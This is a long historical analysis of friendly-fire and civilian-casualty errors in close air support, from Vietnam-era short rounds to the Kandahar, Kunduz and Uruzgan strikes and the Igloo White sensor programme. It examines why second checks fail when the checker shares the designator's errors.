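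In Cambodia on 2 June 1973, a ground commander under attack wanted bombs closer to his troops than the weapons' minimum safe distance. An airborne command post approved the request on condition that he accept responsibility for any short round, which he did. The lead jet carried cluster bombs, which scatter bomblets over a wide area and which crews did not normally use near friendly troops. The controller cleared the strike, and the bomblets wounded three people. Under the rules of engagement, the controller could still have refused if he thought the risk too great or the weapon unsuitable. Project CHECO listed the case as poor judgement on the ground but held that the controller's decision contributed.

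Controllers often asked ground commanders to accept responsibility in this way, sometimes by giving their initials over the radio. Project CHECO called this a "buck-passing" measure that would not have prevented the accidents, and cited cases in 1973 where short rounds happened even though commanders had accepted responsibility. Giving initials establishes who is responsible for a strike but adds no information about where the bombs will land.

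Refusing a strike could also kill people. On 16 October 1971, a South Vietnamese company was pinned down by Viet Cong close enough to throw grenades, and its American adviser asked for napalm 60 metres away. The controller told him that the minimum safe distance was 109 metres. The adviser and the Vietnamese commander both gave their initials, and the controller agreed. One canister killed a soldier and burned seven others. Investigators found no negligence, which is hard to dispute because nobody knows how many men the company would have lost without the strike. According to Adamcik, one investigator thought that South Vietnamese units were willing to accept occasional losses in return for air support.

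The 2 June case is harder to defend because the controller could have refused the cluster bombs and still allowed the strike. The second jet had ordinary bombs, and they hit the target.

### When the message itself was wrong

On 14 June 1973, also in Cambodia, a controller was directing two F-4s for a ground commander with the call sign Hotel Takeo. After the first pass, someone on the radio asked him to move the bombs 100 metres north, and he did. After some confusion on the frequency, the speaker asked him to move them again, this time towards friendly troops. The controller asked the speaker to authenticate himself with a coding device that both sides of the conversation were supposed to have, and the speaker gave the correct reply.

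The speaker was the enemy, using a captured device. The real Hotel Takeo could not get through on the radio, so he asked the regional air support centre to have the airborne command post warn the controller that he was talking to the enemy. By the time the warning arrived, the bombs had wounded four people.

The controller's one independent decision was to put the new mark farther from the friendly troops than the speaker had asked. He knew roughly where they were, and a captured device could not change that. The authentication check could establish only that the speaker had the right equipment, not that he was Hotel Takeo, let alone that the target was a good one.

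A month later, enemy interference led another ground commander to pass on a false correction that moved the bombs 300 metres towards his own men. The jet dropped accurately and wounded 35. Authentication would not have helped, because the correction came from the real commander.

The strike of 1 June 1973 was subject to a check by people outside the Air Force. Before an F-111 could bomb a target in Cambodia by radar, the Cambodian army had to confirm that none of its troops were there. American intelligence staff wrote the target on a card, with coordinates that began with the letters VU. When another office reformatted the details for the American embassy in Phnom Penh, somebody wrote WU instead. The Cambodians checked the WU location and approved it.

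The approval came back under the target's serial number. The intelligence staff saw that the number matched, took the coordinates from their original card and ordered a strike on VU. The F-111 bombed within 30 metres of its aim point, killing one person and wounding 11 among friendly troops on a main road.

Those letters name 100-kilometre-wide squares on the military map, so the Cambodians had checked a place about 100 kilometres from the one the F-111 bombed. They may well have known about the troops on the road, but nobody asked them. In response, the Air Force required staff to spell out the letters as words, such as "Victor Uniform", and to compare the approved coordinates with the original request.

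A similar error on 28 November 1972 killed 21 people and wounded 29, the highest death toll in the study. A South Vietnamese headquarters wrongly decoded a provincial request, which moved the target 30 kilometres north. Other offices then reviewed the request, and one carefully checked the direction of attack and the distance to friendly troops, which were correct for the place the province had wanted bombed. Seven jets dropped their bombs by radio navigation, within the system's normal margin of error. Every later reviewer had worked from the same wrong numbers, and no controller was flying over the target to report what was there.

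Having a controller on the scene did not always prevent mistakes either. On 18 October 1971 an American adviser changed a target's coordinates by one digit, which moved the target a kilometre. The controller answered that he had "a solid copy", but he had heard the old number. He thought he had found the friendly company because he could see a helicopter, purple smoke and people in about the right place, and the company's Vietnamese commander mistakenly confirmed it. Two bombs killed 18 soldiers. The adviser would have heard the wrong digit if he had made the controller read the coordinates back. The new procedure required the adviser and the controller to confirm the coordinates, and the controller to then confirm them again with a higher headquarters.

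The worst accident by total casualties took place on 6 August 1973, when a B-52 crew forgot to change a setting on its bombing computer. The crew was supposed to use a radio beacon in the Cambodian town of Neak Luong only as a reference point, but the bombs fell on the beacon. Project CHECO reports 20 killed and 300 injured, but later accounts put the dead at well over a hundred.

### The people missing from the records

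In every case described so far, someone eventually learned that the bombs had hit the wrong people, who were usually soldiers with radios. The Air Force's definition of a short round also covered civilians, and a few such cases did reach investigators. On 5 September 1972, a bomb fell about 100 metres from its target and killed eight civilians. The district's advisers had not known the civilians were there, and the deaths came to light because other villagers told the ground adviser.

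On the night of 22 June 1972, a gunship crew found vehicles moving on a road near Tay Ninh. A South Vietnamese officer told them to treat anything north of a certain map line as the enemy. The vehicles were two and a half kilometres north of it, and the crew opened fire, wounding 19 people in a civilian convoy. Project CHECO found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It blamed the civilians for travelling on a closed road at night and the army for not making sure everyone knew it was closed. The crew had looked at the vehicles through a night sight, but the rule they applied depended only on where the vehicles were.

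In November 1971 a CBS reporter asked the Secretary of the Air Force, Robert Seamans, about charges of indiscriminate bombing, especially in northern Laos. Seamans replied, as Adamcik quotes him, that pilots learned the Air Force's rules before leaving the United States, reviewed them every 90 days, and had them explained before each mission. He added that aircraft in close support dropped nothing unless a controller on the spot cleared them. He was satisfied that the rules were as complete as any an air force had followed.

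Seamans may have been right about the training, and a controller was present in most of that year's close-support accidents. But his answer assumed that a controller would recognize a civilian on sight. Jonathan Schell, who spent several weeks of 1967 in the back seats of controllers' aircraft, had reason to doubt that.

According to a Kirkus Reviews (1968) summary of Schell's book *The Military Half*, he asked the pilots how they told civilians from the enemy. One said it was a "feel", and another said anyone who ran was Viet Cong. Running could not show who was a fighter, because farmers also run from bombs. Schell saw controllers designate huts and churches as enemy structures, sometimes with white flags flying over them, and he found that 70 per cent of the villages in Quang Ngai province had been destroyed.

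Schell returned to the subject in 2013, in *Jonathan Schell, Seeing the Reality of the Vietnam War, 50 Years Late*. He recalled that soldiers in earlier operations had moved villagers to camps before the bombing, but in the operation he watched in August 1967, nobody had ordered an evacuation. Troops on the ground radioed for strikes and the controllers called them in, while long lines of houses caught fire below. He added that he had seen one aspect of one corner of the war, which was not enough to generalize from.

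A strike pilot could do little about a mistake like this, since he could usually confirm only that he had found the hut marked with smoke. If his bombs hit it, no friendly troops would be nearby to complain, and the strike would go into the records as a success. However, a pilot could in principle have seen one of the white flags and asked about it.

Sometimes the controller had hardly any reason for his choice. *USA bombing Vietnam in 1971* (Hewitt, 2004) reprints a passage by the British war correspondent Max Hastings, who flew in one of two South Vietnamese Skyraiders. The planes circled near the Laotian border for more than an hour, waiting for a target. When fuel ran low, the American controller pointed out some huts east of a river and told the pilots to bomb on his smoke. After landing, Hastings asked what the target had been and whether there were civilians in the huts. He concluded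 that there had been no military objective, only a requirement to record a certain weight of bombs dropped in a certain region. The investigator complained about the same pressure in 1972, but here no friendly unit would report the result.

The troops who asked for strikes had weak evidence themselves. In The Nation's *Vietnam*, a reporter with an American unit asks whether seven people under fire are definitely enemy or could be peasants. A corporal answers that everyone had been told to stay out of the hills. The captain relies on a Viet Cong defector who had pointed the seven out and a patrol that reported their position, then says he will call for napalm. Any controller who took that request would have heard that there were seven enemy soldiers in the hills.

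Body counts further hid such mistakes, because nobody could identify a wrongly chosen target from records that listed dead civilians as enemy soldiers. Officers were supposed to count only enemy soldiers, but Schell writes that in practice they counted virtually every Vietnamese killed, and that high counts helped their careers. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, helicopter gunships killed seven children who were looking after water buffalo, and the Army reported them as enemy soldiers. According to *A My Lai a Month*, the Army claimed 10,899 enemy dead in that operation and captured 748 weapons, or about one weapon for every 15 bodies. The ratio doesn't prove how many of the dead were civilians, since guerrillas could carry off some of the weapons.

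### How much a second check is worth

In some cases, the checker had evidence of the error but missed it or let the strike go ahead anyway. In others, the checker had the same wrong information as the designator. A short formula shows how much the balance between these two groups matters.

Let p be the chance that the designator has picked a wrong target. Let b be the share of those errors that designator and checker have in common, so that the checker cannot see them. Let q be the chance that the checker lets through an error that they could have seen. A shared error always gets through, which happens with probability pb. A visible error gets through only if the checker misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − b)q. Adding the two gives:

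**chance of a wrong strike = p[b + (1 − b)q]**

Suppose the designator is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the checker misses a fifth of visible errors. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for Vietnam. If the checker shares none of the designator's errors, 2 per cent of strikes hit a wrong target. If the checker shares half of them, 6 per cent do. If the checker shares nine-tenths, 9.2 per cent do, barely better than the 10 per cent with no checker.

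When most errors are shared, making the checker more careful achieves very little. With b at 0.9, halving q reduces wrong strikes from 9.2 to 9.1 per cent. Giving the checker a separate source of evidence instead, so that b falls to 0.5, reduces them to 6 per cent. Adding checkers does not help much either. With b at 0.5, a second checker who works independently and is equally good at catching visible errors lowers the figure from 6 to 5.2 per cent, and no number of further checkers can bring it below 5. This limit applied to the seven jets and several offices involved on 28 November 1972.

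Accident records overstate how common shared errors are, because checkers catch many other errors before anyone is hurt. If only a tenth of designators' errors were shared and checkers missed a fifth of the rest, shared errors would still cause 36 per cent of the wrong strikes. Cases in which nobody knew about the friendly troops or civilians make up 35 per cent of Project CHECO's list. That figure can't be used to estimate b, because the category does not match shared errors exactly and the list includes mechanical failures. But the list is compatible with a check that caught most mistakes about friendly troops. Nobody has a list of the failures that involved villagers.

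Reliability engineers have long used a similar quantity, the beta factor, for the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to organizations in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on guarding nuclear sites. He argued that extra guards can make a site less secure, for three reasons. One cause can defeat several guards at once, such as when a guard secretly works for the attackers. Guards may slacken because they expect others to do the work. And managers who feel safer may take more risks.

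Like Sagan's treacherous guard, the enemy soldier with the captured coding device attacked the system with the credentials it used to protect itself. The slackening Sagan described also appears in the 4 July strike. The officer who investigated it wrote that ground commanders had an "unwarranted faith" in the controller's ability to find the target and the pilot's ability to hit it, while controllers and pilots assumed that the ground commander knew where all the friendly troops were. The investigator quoted on the stigma of returning with bombs also made Sagan's last point when he criticized commanders for asking for strikes inside the minimum safe distance because they trusted the airmen so much.

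The formula leaves this out because it treats p as fixed. With b at 0.5 and q at 0.2, the checker stops 40 per cent of the designator's errors. If relying on the checker raised the designator's error rate from 10 to 17 per cent, 10.2 per cent of strikes would hit a wrong target, slightly more than the 10 per cent if the designator had worked alone.

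## What happened to the check when smoke marks were replaced by lasers and coordinates?

A pilot aiming by a smoke mark had to find the smoke, judge how far the target lay from it and keep both in view as he dived. That gave him a few seconds in which he might notice something the controller had missed. With a laser spot or satellite coordinates, he could hit the target without looking at it. The newer marks also avoided the problem of drifting smoke and prevented most aiming errors, so crews and ground troops had good reasons to want them.

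### The shooter's task with each kind of mark

The controller, the pilot and the troops nearby could all see a smoke mark, and any of them could object that it was in the wrong place.

A laser designator sends coded pulses of infrared light at the target. A seeker in the bomb's nose detects pulses with the right code scattering off the target, and the bomb's fins steer it towards the spot they scattered from. From about 1971, under a programme called Pave Nail, the US Air Force fitted fifteen OV-10s with a night sight and a laser designator. One of the two men in the OV-10 kept the laser on the target while a jet overhead released the bomb. Lester credits laser weapons, navigation computers and better ground radar with letting controllers direct strikes at night and in bad weather by the end of the war.

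The jet pilot now had to release the bomb from a region of sky, which airmen call the basket, where the seeker could pick up the laser spot and the bomb could glide to it. He did not have to see the target, and at night he often couldn't. The man with the laser had more control than a controller with smoke rockets ever did. A bomb released in level flight at 15,000 feet takes about 30 seconds to fall, and he had to keep the spot on the target all that time. If he saw a child run out, he could swing the spot onto empty ground. Troops on the ground could no longer correct the mark, because they could not see an infrared spot with the naked eye.

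With satellite coordinates, nobody has to watch the target while the bomb falls. The best-known weapon of this kind is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit on its tail. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, put the price of a kit at $22,000 and report that half of JDAMs land within 20 feet of the aim point, even from 15 miles away. The crew enters the coordinates, flies within range and releases the bomb. After that, nobody can call an ordinary JDAM back. A pilot who sees smoke beside a building with a red cross on its roof has a reason to question the target, but coordinates alone don't show that the target is a clinic.

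A controller can use a data link to send the attack instructions as a digital message, and the target appears as a symbol on the pilot's display without anyone having to copy down numbers. The aircraft can also send video from its camera to a portable receiver on the ground, so that the controller and pilot see the same picture. This makes it much easier for them to agree on which building they mean, but if the picture is misleading, it misleads them both.

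| Mark | What the shooter must do | Who can see the mark | Can anyone redirect the weapon after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Find it, judge the distance to the target and aim | Controller, pilot and nearby troops | No, if the bomb is unguided |
| Laser spot | Release where the bomb can detect the spot | People with a suitable camera | Yes, the person holding the laser |
| Satellite coordinates | Enter them and release within range | Nobody, though several people may hold the numbers | Not with an ordinary JDAM |
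| Symbol or video on a data link | Confirm that it shows the intended target | People with a linked screen | Depends on the weapon |

### What present doctrine requires the controller to see

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on close air support, *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, first defined the joint terminal attack controller in its September 2003 revision. Controllers must now meet common training and certification standards, which the US Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets out for its own people. The manual's 2014 edition, *Close Air Support*, applied during the last of the strikes described here, and a June 2019 edition kept the same basic procedure.

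According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the controller first announces the type of control, then gives the attack briefing in nine lines. The first three lines give the starting point for the attack run, the heading and the distance to the target. The next three give the target's elevation, description and location. The last three give the type of mark, the position of the nearest friendly troops and the aircraft's exit route. The controller adds any restrictions, such as the directions from which the aircraft may attack.

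The pilot must then read back the elevation, the location and the restrictions. In an attack on coordinates, the crew enters the coordinates into the aircraft's system and reads them back from there, which can also expose a typing mistake. But a read-back can only confirm that both people have the same numbers, so it won't reveal that the controller has the wrong place.

Next, the controller and crew may describe landmarks to each other until they are confident they are looking at the same thing, a step airmen call correlation. Finally, the controller gives or withholds clearance. How much the controller must see before deciding depends on which of three types of control is in use.

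| Type | What the controller must see | What the clearance covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both the attacking aircraft and the target, on every attack | One attack |
| 2 | Not necessarily either one, if someone else supplies current information about the target | One attack |
| 3 | Neither, if someone else supplies current information about the target | Several attacks, within limits the controller sets |

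Type 1 is close to what American controllers in Vietnam were supposed to do. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a course text for new officers, controllers use it when the risk assessment requires them to see both the aircraft and the target. The choice does not depend on the weapon, so a controller can insist on seeing both even when the aircraft carries JDAMs.

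In American doctrine, an aircrew using the "bomb on target" method must find the target or its mark, by eye or with a sensor, but an aircrew using "bomb on coordinate" need not. If a commander combines bomb on coordinate with Type 2 control, the controller may be unable to see the target and the aircrew has no duty to look for it. Somebody must have seen it recently, perhaps a scout or a drone crew. But the controller and the aircrew may both be relying on a report of that sighting, and then neither can correct it.

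Forces practise strikes on targets that controllers cannot physically see. *US Forces Train for a Little-Known But Crucial Battlefield Skill* (2022) describes an exercise in Europe that paired controllers with B-52 bombers for targets "beyond line of sight".

Sometimes the crew knows more than the controller. *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, an article by Brady, a US Air Force major, gives an example based on a real strike in the war against Islamic State. An aircrew found an enemy convoy 40 kilometres from any friendly troops. A controller hundreds of kilometres away then gave them Type 2 control by satellite radio and told them the coordinates of the convoy they had found. Brady objects that procedures meant to protect nearby troops make no sense when there are none. The objection is fair as far as friendly fire goes. If the people in the convoy were civilians, though, a distant headquarters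 might have known it from another source. The procedure would have been worth the delay if the controller had passed on that information, but not if the controller only repeated the crew's own coordinates.

### A changed battery, December 2001

On 5 December 2001, a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM on an American special forces position north of Kandahar. The bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies, and wounded about 20 Americans and 18 Afghans. Hamid Karzai, soon to lead Afghanistan's interim government, was there and survived. In March 2002, when Central Command had still not explained the error publicly, a senior defence official described it to the *Washington Post*.

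The controller knew where the Taliban outpost was, and a few minutes earlier he had used a handheld satellite receiver to work out its coordinates for a Navy jet. The crew of a B-52 needed them in a different format, so he did the calculation again, and then the battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own position. He did not know it was designed to do this, and he passed those coordinates to the B-52.

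The crew had only the coordinates. The *Post*'s account mentions no doubt on either side, and it is hard to see what would have caused any. In Vietnam, if a controller had put smoke on a friendly position, the men there would have seen it and radioed a warning, but nobody on this hill could see that they were the target.

Today's nine-line briefing might not have saved them. A read-back would have confirmed the wrong numbers. The line on friendly troops gives their direction and distance from the target, so if the controller gives the wrong target position, the crew will plot the friendly troops in the wrong place too. Suppose he mistakenly gives his own position as the target and adds that friendly troops are two kilometres south. A crew plotting this will see a safe two-kilometre gap. To catch the mistake, they need the troops' position from another source, such as a headquarters map or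 a tracking beacon. The controller could also have put the new coordinates and those he had given the Navy jet into the same format and compared them.

### Two tankers on a sandbank, September 2009

The pilots in the strike at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, did have doubts. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. Villagers came to collect the fuel. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, feared that the Taliban would use the tankers to attack his men. To get aircraft, the Germans declared "troops in contact", which means that friendly soldiers are fighting the enemy, although none were.

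Two American F-15Es arrived after one in the morning. Their infrared cameras showed a crowd around the trucks, and Klein and his controller watched the video on a screen at the base. The video didn't show who the people were, so Klein relied on one Afghan informant, who insisted by telephone that everyone on the sandbank was an insurgent.

The F-15E crews asked whether the people posed an imminent threat. The controller replied that they did, and that they would probably attack the base once they had unloaded the fuel. The crews repeatedly offered to fly low over the trucks first as a show of force, but the controller refused on Klein's orders. At about 1.50 a.m., one of the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs, which landed where the crew aimed them. Nobody has established how many people died. NATO's investigation gave a range of up to 142, and Germany later paid compensation for 91 dead and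 11 badly injured.

A strike pilot in Vietnam could rarely have asked these questions, because he usually had only minutes over the target and saw only trees. The F-15E crews could circle in the dark and watch a crowd for half an hour, and they noticed that it did not look like a battle. But their questions went back to the Germans, who relied on the same informant to answer them. Similarly, in the strike of 21 October 1972, a controller asked about a suspicious target and the ground commander, who was mistaken, confirmed it.

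A low pass would have been a better test, because its result would not have depended on what Klein believed. It could not have proved who was a civilian, since fighters run from jets too. But many of the villagers would probably have left, and the tankers would still have been stuck. Klein had some reason to fear that the fighters would also escape. The pilots could have refused to bomb, since American doctrine lets a crew abort. But a controller had declared troops in contact, which meant, in effect, that soldiers might die if the pilots waited, and they could not know that the declaration was false.

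### Three vehicles in Uruzgan, February 2010

Five and a half months later, the person describing the target was on a different continent. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, when three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians appeared on roads some way off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the special forces unit on the ground watched the vehicles over more than four hours.

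The controller and his ground commander, who would have to approve any strike, depended on what others told them by radio. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, typed what they saw into a chat window, and the Predator crew read the messages and passed them to the controller. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Derek Gregory's essay for Geographical Imaginations, uses the investigation file to trace what happened to the messages on the way.

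At 5.36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The Predator's sensor operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour, then said it might be a teenager. The pilot complained, "Why didn't he say possible child?" At 5.38 the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the controller about "two possible children" and a possible rifle. The screeners had not used the word "possible" about the children. A few minutes later, the crew thought they saw a scuffle, and the pilot reported a potential use of human shields without asking the screeners.

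Somebody did voice doubt several times, but it grew weaker as it was passed along. The crew also treated evidence of innocence as suspicious. When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban. The pilot said he would make his radio calls and then find that the screeners had typed the same thing, as though they were there to confirm what he had already decided.

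Having more people watch the video did not help. The screeners' commander in Florida doubled every position on the shift, but everyone saw the same narrow picture. The Predator's video was also playing on a giant screen at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, where the captain on duty had been in the job for three weeks. He made no log entries for two hours after 5.36. The three more senior officers could have given the men at Khod a second opinion, but they were asleep and he saw no reason to wake them.

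The message to the helicopters changed too. The ground commander had declared an "AirTIC", an informal request for aircraft in case fighting broke out, but the crews of two OH-58 Kiowa helicopters received it as an ordinary "TIC", meaning troops in contact. Shortly after take-off, they repeated back that they understood there were two or three trucks with heavy weapons, and 35 to 50 Taliban manoeuvring against friendly positions. Nobody had seen heavy weapons on the trucks. The crews thought they were flying to rescue men under attack, and they had no access to the chat messages that mentioned children.

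The Kiowas fired missiles and rockets into the convoy. The Predator, with one missile left, did not fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the helicopters stopped when a crew saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were among the passengers. The attack therefore ended because a shooter looked at the people being attacked and saw something inconsistent with the description, but this happened only after the first missiles had struck.

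U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured, though Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* treats the number of dead as still unclear. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, praised the ground commander for waiting several hours, but found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. McHale blamed the Predator crew for ignoring or playing down information that the convoy might not be hostile, and the command posts for failing to analyse the information they had.

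Holder (2021) argues in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the people involved worked to make a strike they already wanted fit the rules. The transcript gives this some support, since the crew kept looking for weapons and talked about how the possible presence of children would affect their authority to shoot. If Holder is right, another rule requiring positive identification would have given them one more requirement to satisfy without giving them any new evidence about the passengers.

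### The hospital at Kunduz, October 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). Afghan and American special forces had been fighting for days to retake the city from the Taliban. They wanted the gunship to fire at a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. The controller was at a police compound and could not see either building.

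General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, summarized the investigation's main findings in November 2015. CENTCOM (2016), the American command responsible for the region, released a redacted version of the investigation the following April. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing, in response to a report of troops in contact. Its data link then failed, so it could not send video or receive electronic messages. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit, which made their targeting system less accurate.

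When the gunship's crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the sensors pointed at an empty field. The coordinates were correct, but the crew reasonably doubted them, so they asked for a description and looked for a matching building. The nearest large one was the hospital, which roughly fitted what Afghan soldiers had told the Americans. When the gunship later returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the right building, but the crew stayed with the hospital, which fitted the description.

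The crew had voiced doubt about the location, but the controller could not settle it because he had no view of the site. The crew also reported people walking about in the compound. The controller replied that the Taliban controlled it, so those people were hostile. His inference was sound for the intelligence building, but he did not know that the crew was describing a hospital. The crew saw no hostile activity there. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the ground commander and the aircrew both believed the gunship was firing at the intended target.

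MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the American military, which had put the hospital on a list of places not to attack. According to the Press Herald, General Joseph Votel, the head of CENTCOM, said the crew did not have the list because they had left in a hurry. Their headquarters at Bagram had it. One minute before firing, the crew sent Bagram the coordinates of their target, which were the hospital's, but nobody compared them with the list in time.

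The gunship began firing at 2.08 a.m. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) telephoned Bagram at about 2.20, but the officers there and the commander in Kunduz did not understand what had happened until 2.37, by which time the firing had stopped. American investigators counted 30 dead. MSF later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

This case shows that having the shooter look at the target is not always enough. The crew watched the hospital for a long time with good sensors, and what they saw led them away from a correct set of coordinates. They did not know what the building was, and at night they could not see any sign that it was a hospital. The military responded by requiring crews to load the list of protected places before take-off. That is a sensible change, because the list comes from a different source than the controller's description. However, it can protect only places whose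 owners have told the military where they are, and nobody could have put the vehicles in Uruzgan on it.

### What better aim could and could not fix

JDAMs are much more accurate than bombs dropped in a steep dive in Vietnam, so the four disasters don't show that smoke was safer. Half of JDAMs land within 20 feet of the target, whereas the American command estimated 300 feet for the steep dive, so the circle that catches half the bombs now has less than half of one per cent of the area. Markham and Schmitt write that American planners in the Second World War would have needed about 9,000 bombs from 1,500 B-17s to be fairly sure of destroying a single small target. A crew that needs one bomb puts far fewer people near the target at risk.

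The crews are also safer. They can release a JDAM from miles away, beyond the reach of most guns, while a Vietnam pilot had to dive towards people shooting at him. A crew under less pressure has more time to think and to use a good camera, as the F-15E crews at Kunduz did. Commanders adopted these weapons quickly. Markham and Schmitt report that precision munitions accounted for 8.8 per cent of attacks in the 1991 Gulf War and about two-thirds in the opening phases of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq a decade later.

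The Air Force's accident list for 1972 and 1973 suggests that a laser spot might have prevented most of the accidents caused by inaccurate bombing and some of those caused by a wrongly identified target. On 4 July 1972, the spot would not have drifted as the smoke did, though the cloud might have blocked the beam. Where nobody knew that friendly troops or civilians were in the area, better aim would also have saved some of them if they were 200 metres from the target and the bombs fell wide, but not if they were at the aim point.

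Markham and Schmitt make the same distinction. They define accuracy as a weapon's ability to hit a chosen point, while precision also requires finding and identifying the right target. Early in the fighting in Afghanistan, American aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses by mistake, though every weapon landed exactly where the crew had aimed it.

Newer marks also allow a kind of mistake that smoke did not. In 2001 a receiver showed coordinates for the wrong place in the correct format, so a pilot would have seen nothing odd in the numbers. Data links reduce copying errors, but they transmit a wrong target as accurately as a correct one. Controllers using shared video can be almost certain that they and the pilot mean the same truck, and it is easy to confuse this certainty with knowing who is inside. In the formula for shared errors, a common picture reduces the chance that the shooter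 attacks something other than what the designator chose, but may raise the share of the designator's mistakes that the shooter cannot detect.

Greater accuracy makes those mistakes more deadly, too. When bombs often fell wide, people a controller had mistaken for the enemy might survive because the bombs missed. A guided bomb is likely to hit them unless somebody notices the mistake before release or, if the bomb is laser-guided, during the last half-minute of its fall.

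## What happened when sensors chose the targets on the Ho Chi Minh Trail?

During the same war, the US Air Force tried using sensors instead of a person to designate targets in Laos. Under a programme called Igloo White, aircraft dropped the sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies south. Officers at a centre in Thailand worked out targets from the signals. Sometimes a controller then flew out to look. At other times a jet bombed a point on the map at a set minute, in darkness or through cloud, without its crew seeing any trucks.

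Scientists advising the Pentagon recommended the sensor system in the summer of 1966, after concluding that bombing North Vietnam was having no real effect on the fighting in the South. It began operating on 1 December 1967. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, the surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion. Laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million, and running the system cost about $200 million a year.

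### From a tremor to a bomb

Some sensors stuck nose-first in the ground and detected vibration, while others hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up sound. In 1972 a simple seismic sensor cost $619, and one that could also transmit sound cost $1,452. Crews had to keep replacing them. Gatlin (1968) records in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, a Project CHECO study, that by 23 March 1968 aircraft had dropped 886 sensors in the main truck-hunting area, of which 177 still worked.

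Crews planted the sensors in strings beside a road. An aircraft circling above them relayed their signals to the centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where a unit called Task Force Alpha ran the computers. The most automated kind of strike, Commando Bolt, began in November 1969. The table is based on Caine's (1970) description in *Igloo White, July 1968*, a later study in the same series.

| Step | Who or what did it |
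|---|---|
| Detect a vibration and transmit the sensor's identity code | Sensor |
| Relay the signal to Thailand | Equipment on the aircraft, usually without help from its crew |
| Sort the signals by sensor and by minute | Computer |
| Listen to sounds and label them as trucks, aircraft or voices | Audio specialists |
| Decide whether a pattern of signals was a convoy | An intelligence officer and a controller, at screens |
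| Project the convoy's movement and arrival times | Computer |
| Choose the point and the minute for the strike | The same two officers |
| Fly to the point and bomb | Aircrew, often by radio navigation |

The prediction used simple arithmetic. If two sensors 850 metres apart responded three minutes apart, whatever had passed them was moving at 17 kilometres an hour and would reach a point 3.4 kilometres farther on in 12 minutes. The officers estimated the number of trucks from how long each sensor stayed active. A line they called a "worm" moved down a map of the road on their screens at the speed the computer had calculated.

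The jets usually dropped cluster bombs that covered a strip of road about 900 metres long. A truck moving at 17 kilometres an hour crosses half of that in just over a minute and a half, so a two-minute stop could make the bombs miss. The officers therefore kept updating the arrival time and could tell the jets to drop long or short.

One of the two officers, a senior fighter pilot, held the title of forward air controller. He had the authority to call for a strike, but he worked on a balcony in the control room at Nakhon Phanom and could not see the ground as a forward air controller normally would.

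### When someone still went to look

In the first months, the centre radioed likely targets to a command post in a C-130 transport, whose staff could send a controller to find the trucks before any jet attacked. This procedure most resembled an ordinary controller's strike, but it seldom worked as planners intended. By Gatlin's figures, the centre passed on 3,964 targets between 1 December 1967 and 24 March 1968. Controllers confirmed 446 of them, about 11 per cent, and aircraft attacked 370.

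The records for January 1968 list reasons why nobody confirmed 1,114 targets. Strikes were already in progress in 328 cases, bad weather covered 155 targets, and no controller was free for 138. Another 374 are marked "no visual contact", which presumably means a controller looked and saw nothing. If so, controllers found trucks in roughly one search in six, since they confirmed only 79 targets that month.

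The other five were not necessarily false alarms. A convoy could pull under the trees before the controller arrived, and on the way he often spotted other trucks and attacked those instead. His second look could confirm a target, but finding no trucks rarely proved that there had been none.

This left the officers at the centre, most of them lieutenants, without a way to learn from their mistakes. Each received a new printout every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour shift, and had to distinguish convoys from thunder, animals, gunfire and exploding bombs. Every officer Gatlin interviewed wanted to hear more often whether a controller had found anything. Without this feedback, he wrote, they became less willing to declare targets and less confident in those they did declare. Automation bias would have had the opposite effect, making them more willing to declare targets and more confident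 in them.

The sensors were apparently good at counting trucks. A Seventh Air Force study of November 1969 compared their estimates with what controllers saw and found the numbers very close, with a slight tendency to overcount large convoys. But such a comparison covers only trucks that a controller found.

Commando Bolt used two kinds of team. In a "Panther" team, a controller in a light aircraft waited near the road with two slow A-1 attack planes, went where the centre sent him, and looked for the trucks himself. This required clear weather and few anti-aircraft guns. "Flasher" teams flew jets and could operate in bad weather and against more guns. The lead F-4 found its position with LORAN, a navigation system that compares the arrival times of radio signals from ground stations. Some Flasher teams used A-6s instead, whose radar detected moving vehicles, so their crews could at least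 check that something was on the road.

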